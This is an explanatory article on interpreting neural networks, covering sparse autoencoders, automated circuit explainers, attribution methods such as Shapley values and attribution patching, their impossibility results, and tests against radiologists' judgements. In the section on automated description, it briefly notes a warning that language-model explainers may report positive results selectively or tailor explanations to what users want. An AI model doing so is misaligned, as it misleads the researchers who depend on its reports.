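# Human judgement and automated attribution in explaining complex models

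## What is explained, and the jobs done by people and by machines

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of written rules. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters. Nobody specifies how the trained network should turn an input into an output or can read its method directly from the parameters. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover this method, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internal computation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

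At first, people did most of this work by looking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, around 2015, researchers went through the units of language-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Networks have since become too large for that method. Algorithms now assign credit to a network's inputs and parts, and language models write descriptions of those parts and test them. How far these tools can replace human judgement depends on what they are explaining and which part of the work they take over.

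### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single unit in a network that produces one number, its activation, for each input. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is high whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If artificially raising the activation also pushes the output towards blue things, it is reasonable to conclude that the neuron stands for blue. This conclusion requires evidence of both a pattern in what activates the neuron and an effect on what the model does.

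Researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues also cite recent work that finds comparatively interpretable representations in the wide inner layers of unmodified language models.

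The usual response has been to study features instead. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a list of 1,000 numbers, which is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, typically a mixture of many neurons, that may stand for one concept. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, with one entry per candidate feature. Its decoder, D, then tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

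‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in z and pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few features are active for any one input. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher will give up for fewer active features.

An SAE yields numbered directions, sometimes millions of them, and a person or a language model still has to work out what each one stands for. The features also do not capture everything in the model, so even perfect descriptions of them would leave part of it unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

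A circuit is the set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. In a well-studied case, a language model given "A B C A B" predicts "C". Two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another, together find the earlier "A B" and retrieve what followed it.

### Attribution

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what receives the score.

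Attribution to inputs scores the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image. One of the simplest methods covers parts of an image with grey squares and records how much the prediction changes. Attribution to internal components scores parts of the network itself. A researcher can run a language model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with its value from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. The swap picks out components that carry the difference between the two prompts, but misses what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Attribution to training data scores the examples from which the model learned. The direct method removes one example, retrains the model and compares the results, but this takes so much computation that most practical methods approximate it.

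Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods form one family because each of them disturbs something, measures the output's sensitivity to small changes, or fits a simple linear model to the complicated one. But they are used to answer different questions. For a program that reads chest X-rays, different methods would score regions of the image, units in the network, or X-rays in the training set. None of the scores comes with a reason. For example, a heatmap (an image coloured by attribution score) can show that one corner of an X-ray mattered, but not which feature of that corner made it matter.

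### Locating, describing and checking

Explaining a model therefore involves three jobs: locating what mattered, describing what it does, and checking the description. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work almost the same way, into decomposition, description and validation. Locating is slightly broader than decomposition because it also includes picking out the relevant parts of a network that someone has already decomposed.

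Software now does much of the work of locating the components behind a behaviour. Early analysts designed every intervention on a circuit themselves, whereas tools such as ACDC (2023) automatically test the connections in a network and prune those that the behaviour does not need. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, observe that explaining the located components has remained largely manual. People also contribute to locating components by choosing which behaviour to study and which inputs represent it.

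People and machines mostly write descriptions from the same material, the top-activating examples, which are the inputs on which a neuron or feature is most active. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of image models, participants looked at such images, overlaid with heatmaps, and typed what they thought the feature was about. In a companion task, they clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to appear. Language models can also write the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university course, describes the method that OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI's researchers ran a small language model on 50,000 text samples, picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most, and had GPT-4 write a short description from them. The person or model that writes the description is called the explainer, in this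 case GPT-4.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) gives two reasons to automate this step. A researcher who reads the examples may find a concept that fits a conclusion they already hold, and nobody has time to label many hundreds of features. The second reason is hard to dispute, but the first is weaker because language models have biases of their own. Barez and colleagues warn that these models may report positive results selectively or fit an explanation to what they infer the user wants, and that one explainer's systematic error can spread to every feature it labels. Human analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another.

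A description begins as a hypothesis, whether a person or a machine writes it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that top-activating examples can suggest a convincing pattern even for an arbitrary direction. Researchers therefore need to test what the description predicts. In OpenAI's method, another language model is given the description and predicts the neuron's activations on a set of texts, and the researchers compare these predictions with the real values. A person can also make the predictions. A stronger test is to intervene on the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies.

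An interpretability agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments, can also attempt this. Khan and colleagues built one called HYVE. It receives a circuit that other tools have located, inspects the activity of each component, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the test contradicts the proposal, HYVE starts again. The researchers tried HYVE on 84 small models with 163 components, whose true roles they could trace from the programs behind the models. With the best of four language models, HYVE chose the right role from five categories for 79% of components. Naming the most common category every time would have scored 44%. Its free-text descriptions did less well, averaging at best 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger language models, which date from the first half of 2026, usually started from hypotheses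 that fitted their observations. Their failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, code that did not run, or questions they left unresolved.

Some pipelines automate all three jobs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), software selects the 40 text excerpts that score highest for an internal signal, and a language model writes an interpretation of them. A language model then judges whether the interpretation fits each of 40 excerpts, half of which are random controls. People still chose the collection of texts, the number of excerpts and the wording of the prompts. An analyst who labels features "by hand" also relies on software, which has run the network over thousands of texts and sorted the results. Khan and colleagues combined human and automated judgement more openly. Language models graded HYVE's descriptions, and two people graded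 a subset of 68 to check whether the models' grades were reliable.

People and machines usually share the work, so the choice is about who does which job, on how many items, and who reviews whose work. Barez and colleagues propose that machines extract candidates, rank them, and draft explanations, while people set the scope, audit a sample (5%, for example), investigate failures, and draw the conclusions. They offer this as good practice, not as a measured optimum.

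People are also the audience for explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several social purposes of explanation: helping the reader predict future decisions, showing whether the explainer has understood, correcting a misunderstanding, assigning blame to a part, and persuading. A developer looking for a fault mainly needs blame assigned to the right part. The reader's understanding also limits what can serve as an explanation. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some of a network's computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. In those cases, the reader may find a familiar phrase more satisfying than a more accurate account.

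### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on separating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) because many researchers had treated them as one. A medical example from 2018 shows how much they can differ.

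For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

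To test whether classifiers exploited this, the team assembled training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% at each, the classifier scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The classifier relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of the diagnosis. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap under the uneven split is too large to be due to chance.

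The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners and, in some images, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. These heatmaps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but they do not come from the pneumonia classifier. The evidence that pneumonia classifiers relied on the hospital to make predictions comes from the experiment with the lopsided training sets.

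Suppose a doctor asks why such a classifier flagged a particular X-ray. A radiologist asked to mark the reason would mark the lung, because pneumonia shows there. If the classifier relies on hospital cues, a faithful attribution would mark one of those, such as the token in the corner. The radiologist's answer is far more plausible and is correct about pneumonia, but it misidentifies why the classifier flagged the X-ray.

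The token was only the visible part of the cue. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners and image processing could account for this. A faithful heatmap might therefore also highlight the lung, correctly showing a region the classifier used, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier had found disease there. Human inspection was part of the remedy. Another network had separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without error, and the researchers noticed that the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text only when they looked through images themselves.

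Later models had the same problem as the 2018 classifiers. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that the models it tested lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Barez and colleagues still cite such shortcuts as one reason good test results cannot establish how a model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from the distinction that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They considered a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggested that this may be the worst case. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagined a system that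 highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

The rule applies to people's opinions, and extending it to ban people from checking would go too far. A person can use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a new input, and the prediction can then be checked against the model's actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg list this procedure, forward simulation, among the existing tests. Its weakness is that someone who knows the subject may predict well without the explanation. People can also grade explanations against a mechanism that researchers deliberately built into a test model, as Khan and colleagues' two graders did.

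No such answer key exists for ordinary models. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses some of it. They asked for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to use, a request that has not yet been met. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model.

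Any comparison of people with automation has to rely on these imperfect measures and answer three questions. It must ask which is more faithful to the model; how much time and money each takes, including the work of finding errors later; and for which purposes the result is good enough. The purpose matters because a developer can quickly test a doubtful explanation and discard it, while a defendant may have no way to test the one that the judge believed.

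## What mathematics says about attribution scores

An attribution method is a formula, and researchers have proposed dozens. The leading ones give different scores even for a function with two inputs. The scores still look more objective than a radiologist's marks on an X-ray, because a computer can apply each formula to any prediction without anyone having to interpret the input.

Take logical OR, whose output is 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1:

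f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Suppose that a lender's program refuses a loan (f = 1) if the applicant has missed a payment (x₁ = 1) or has gone bankrupt (x₂ = 1). One applicant has done both, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. How much did the missed payment and the bankruptcy each contribute to the refusal?

### Credit for inputs

The quickest method uses the gradient. It scores input i by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output changes when xᵢ moves slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. In the example, the slope for missed payments is 1 − x₂ and the slope for bankruptcy is 1 − x₁, so both scores are 0 at (1, 1).

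Another method removes one input and records the change in the output. A program usually cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst substitutes a value from a reference input, called the baseline. If the baseline is a clean record, (0, 0), removing the missed payment gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. Removing the bankruptcy also gives 0. Either mark alone is enough for a refusal, so removing only one does not change the output.

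These two zeros are correct answers to a narrow question, but a reader who saw only them might conclude that neither mark had anything to do with the refusal.

Shapley values avoid this by considering the inputs in combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP, a family of methods from 2017, applies them to models. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present and the rest have their baseline values. With d inputs, the score of input j is

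φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The formula amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the output when j arrives. For the loan there are two orders. If the missed payment arrives first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and if it arrives second, the output is already 1 and stays there. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry the bankruptcy also gets 0.5. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets to consider, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

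Integrated gradients reach the same answer by a different route. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds up the slopes along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so each slope is 1 − α, which falls from 1 to 0. Each mark's score is the integral of its slope, 0.5. The plain gradient uses only the slope at the end of the line, where the output has stopped rising.

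Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Here, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. The gradient and single removal do not have this property.

LIME, another popular method, alters the input many times, runs the model on the altered copies and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. If the copies cover the four possible loan records equally, the fit gives each mark 0.5. If the copies are small, symmetrical variations around (1, 1), the fit gives each mark 0. LIME's scores can therefore match those of either camp, depending on how far the analyst allows the copies to differ from the input.

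### The choices inside the calculation

The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the analyst compares the applicant with someone who has missed a payment but never gone bankrupt, (1, 0), then f = 1 for both, because that person would also be refused a loan. There is no difference to share out, so the Shapley and integrated gradients scores are all 0. If the analyst instead averages over the four possible records, treating them as equally common, the average output is 0.75 and each mark gets a Shapley score of 0.125.

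| Method | Baseline | Missed payment | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | average of all four records | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The scores also depend on the path. If integrated gradients went from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0), the missed payment would get all the credit and the bankruptcy none. A path through (0, 1) would reverse this.

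When inputs are related, the scores also depend on how an absent input is filled in. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common methods. The interventional method fills it in without regard to the inputs that are present, and the conditional method uses values that normally accompany them. Suppose a program uses only missed payments, f = x₁, in a population where half of the people have both a missed payment and a bankruptcy and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the interventional scores are 0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for the bankruptcy. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, so an input that the program never uses gets half the credit. The interventional method avoids this, but it requires running the program on combinations that never occur, such as a bankrupt applicant with no missed payments. Sarpong and Commey (2026)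 note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods are certain to agree only when the inputs are independent.

The model does not determine any of these choices. Someone has to decide whether to explain the applicant's refusal by comparing it with a clean record, a typical record or a record that differs in one respect. Software often applies a default, in which case whoever set the default made that judgement. The automatic procedure therefore depends on human judgement before it produces any scores, and a heatmap or bar chart seldom shows what that person decided. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

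### Credit for components

Inside a network, the counterpart of single removal is activation patching, which swaps a component's activation between two runs, as in the example of the French and Italian capitals. Let M be a number read from the output, such as the model's preference for Paris over Rome. If a component's activation is a in one run and a + δ in the other, its effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

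The OR function shows why the direction of the swap matters. Let x₁ and x₂ now be the activations of two components, both 1 on a normal prompt and both 0 on a corrupted one. Copying the first component's normal value into the corrupted run changes the output by f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1. Copying its corrupted value into the normal run changes the output by f(0, 1) − f(1, 1) = 0. The first component is sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour, because the second is a backup. Researchers patch in both directions, and an analyst who tries only one can miss a component or overlook its backup.

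Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on the gradient:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying the slope of the output M at the starting activation by the size of the swap. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), this takes two forward passes, which run the model, and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes at once. The estimate is exact for OR, because OR is linear in each input when the other is fixed. It is inaccurate when M is curved. If M(a) = a² and the swap raises a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2.

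Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split this error into a main part and a remainder:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H measures the curvature of M, or how fast its slopes change. For a², the curvature is 2, so the main part of the error is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. Adding this to the estimate gives the correct answer, 3. The researchers divide the size of the main part by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, here ½. When the score approaches 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the analyst should correct the estimate for that component or patch the component directly.

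The relevant curvature comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that it was between 2 and 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. Their network-wide correction, applied in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

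Other work has also failed to trace the error in attribution patching to a single part of the model. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm, an operation that rescales activations throughout a language model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares GPT-2 Small with a copy fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and a copy fine-tuned normally. Attribution patching was about equally inaccurate in all three.

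The inaccuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the effects estimated by attribution patching with those measured by activation patching in models that control robots. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers altered the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any alteration, but activation patching measured a negative effect.

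A common precaution is to run attribution patching on every component and then measure those with the largest estimates exactly. This catches components that the estimate overrates, but not those that it wrongly scores near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways the method produces these false negatives. They changed it to address both and provided a way to bound the probability that any remain. Even without these changes, attribution patching beat every other fast approximation they investigated.

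A newer approach uses some of the exact measurements to learn how the estimates go wrong. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measured a small representative sample of components, took the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%. Better estimates of the effect of one component at a time do not show that a circuit built from the highest-scoring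 components is faithful, because components can interact when an analyst changes several at once.

### What the scores cannot reveal

People usually want an attribution to help answer another question. The loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether clearing one mark would change the decision. Under the OR rule it would not, although scores of 0.5 and 0.5 suggest that it would help.

Another lender refuses only applicants with both marks, f = x₁x₂. With a clean record as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients again give 0.5 to each mark, but clearing either mark would now reverse the refusal. Because the two programs produce identical scores but require different advice, even a skilled reader could not tell the applicant what to do from the scores alone.

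*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds separate functions of each input, each input's score comes from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

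The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave in almost any way near the input while keeping the same average behaviour over the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem further assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

To illustrate the argument with a single input, compare g(x) = x with h(x) = 3x − 2x², using a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give both a score of 1. But at the input, g is rising with a slope of 1 and h is falling with a slope of −1. The score depends only on the difference between the function's values at the input and the baseline, so it doesn't determine how the function behaves near the input. The same problem occurs with more inputs, because linearity allows such functions to be combined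 into a model with many inputs without changing any input's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test in which a user looks at a score and decides whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Someone who ignored the score and answered "raise" at random 70% of the time would be right in 70% of the cases where the output rises and 30% of the cases where it falls, and for any such guesser the two rates add up to 1. They prove that no rule for reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a sum above 1 across all the models in the class. They apply the result to predicting a model's behaviour near an input, finding features it wrongly relies on, and advising people how to obtain a different decision.

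This worst-case result shows that SHAP scores alone do not justify the inference, even when the software computes them perfectly. It does not show that they are useless on a typical model, and a user who knows that a model is simple can rule out functions like h.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then querying the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing the missed payment would help can ask for the output at (0, 1). That one query distinguishes the OR lender from the lender who requires both marks. Questions about a range of possible changes need more queries, but a computer can often run them quickly. A person still has to judge which changes count and how large an effect matters, but the answer then bears directly on the user's decision.

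The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. The gradient does correctly describe the effect of a very small change to the input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how far beyond the input a user can trust it, for models of tabular data. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that match the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it further restricts how the remaining functions could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

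By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can bend sharply next to the input. They become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees (models that predict through a series of yes-or-no splits) of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. People often average SHAP values over many cases to understand a model as a whole, but an uninformative method remains uninformative with any finite number of explanations.

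The standard is strict, since it concerns what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues see the problem in high-stakes uses, where the recipient expects to rely on the explanation. They do not infer that people should stop using these methods. A developer exploring data or looking for a bug can treat a score as a hint and test it.

Related inputs create a separate difficulty in ranking features by importance. If two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Retraining can change which of the two features the model relies on more, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong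 about some of the models. Leaving the two features tied avoids this problem by giving up completeness.

### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

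The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. The pairs that agreed consistently tended to share a step in the calculation. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input.

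Disagreement also depended on the units the analyst chose to score. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP scored large patches, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods define attribution differently, so two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Someone who has to act on an explanation must still choose between them. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

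*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This might make a new model easier to work with, but it changes the model and does not show which explanation of the old one was right. Agreement also cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, since two methods with the same flaw can agree.

### Checks against random models

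Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing the right attribution by checking whether its scores depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this for methods that produce heatmaps of images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. If a method explains what a network has learned, its heatmaps should change in both tests.

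The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same even after the researchers randomised every layer. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

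In one integrated gradients heatmap, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. However, the positive and negative signs had stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the network is doing. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network for a working one.

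Later work identified limits on what the checks can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task, as well as the method, can explain why a heatmap barely changes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the activity below them intact, so a good heatmap should still partly resemble the original. A noisy method can also score well, because noise makes any two heatmaps look different. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. The failure of Guided Backpropagation is harder to dismiss, because its heatmaps changed little even when the whole network was randomised.

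### Benchmarks with known answers

More recent benchmarks score attribution methods on models or data whose important inputs are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies small, hand-built networks whose correct attributions can be worked out from their formulas. These attributions still depend on a baseline, which the designers had to choose.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three kinds of tabular data and trained a network on each. The data had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table shows the average correlation between each method's ranking of the features and the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

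| Method | Linear data | Nonlinear data | Data with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |

Among the four established methods, LIME was the best on linear data and the worst on the other two kinds. This makes sense because LIME fits a linear model. SHAP did better than LIME on those two kinds, but on the nonlinear data it still gave 41% of its credit to features that had no effect on the outcome. Splitting the credit evenly among all features would have given them 75%.

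AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, had the highest correlation on all three. Katakam also tested the five methods on two real datasets, about income and credit card default. The test replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their average values, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The methods performed almost equally, but AGOP-IxG led on neither dataset and came last on the income data. Katakam concludes that no method is best in all settings and advises developers to show users which method they chose and how accurate it is.

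For the two harder kinds of data in the benchmark, Katakam chose to compute the correct scores by multiplying each input by the gradient of the function that generated the data. By this rule, both marks in the loan example would score 0, and the 0.5 from Shapley values would count as an error. The benchmark's correct scores also describe the function that generated the data, which the trained network may have learned only approximately. Katakam reduced this problem by leaving out cases that the network got wrong, but a network can reach the right answer through a different calculation.

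Whether a score is an error can depend on whether the user is asking about the model or the world. Suppose a model detects fever by taking a skin thermometer's reading and subtracting the effect of a warm room. Room temperature is unrelated to fever, but the model needs it to correct the reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and the plain gradient all give importance to such variables, and treats this as a defect. It is a defect for a doctor looking for signs of illness, but a score of zero would mislead a developer who wants to know what the model uses.

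## Experiments on whether attributions match human judgement and help people

A doctor and a developer can want different things from the same attribution, so researchers have also tested attributions with people. Some experiments compare the regions or words that a method scores highly with those that people mark as important. Others give people the attributions and measure whether this helps them predict the model's outputs, catch its mistakes or improve it.

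### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with the outlines that radiologists drew on the same images. It tested seven methods, including GradCAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays. The findings included an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and support devices such as tubes.

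Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Radiologists disagree about where a finding begins and ends, so even an expert will not match the reference outlines perfectly. The radiologists knew which findings were present, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only X-rays in which the network had also detected the finding.

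They converted each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then measured overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is how often the highest-scoring point falls inside the reference outline. A heatmap can have low overlap and still count as a hit, as one heatmap for fluid around the lungs did with an overlap of only 0.078.

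GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Its hit rate was significantly lower than the radiologists' for seven of the ten findings and significantly higher for none.

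The network detected support devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's strongest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the heatmap misrepresented what the network used, or the network recognised these X-rays by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault.

Some of their evidence suggests that the gap came from the method. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. GradCAM uses a late layer that keeps only a coarse grid of positions, so its heatmaps cannot trace a thin tube. But the heatmaps also matched the radiologists better when the network was more confident, which could mean that part of the gap came from the network.

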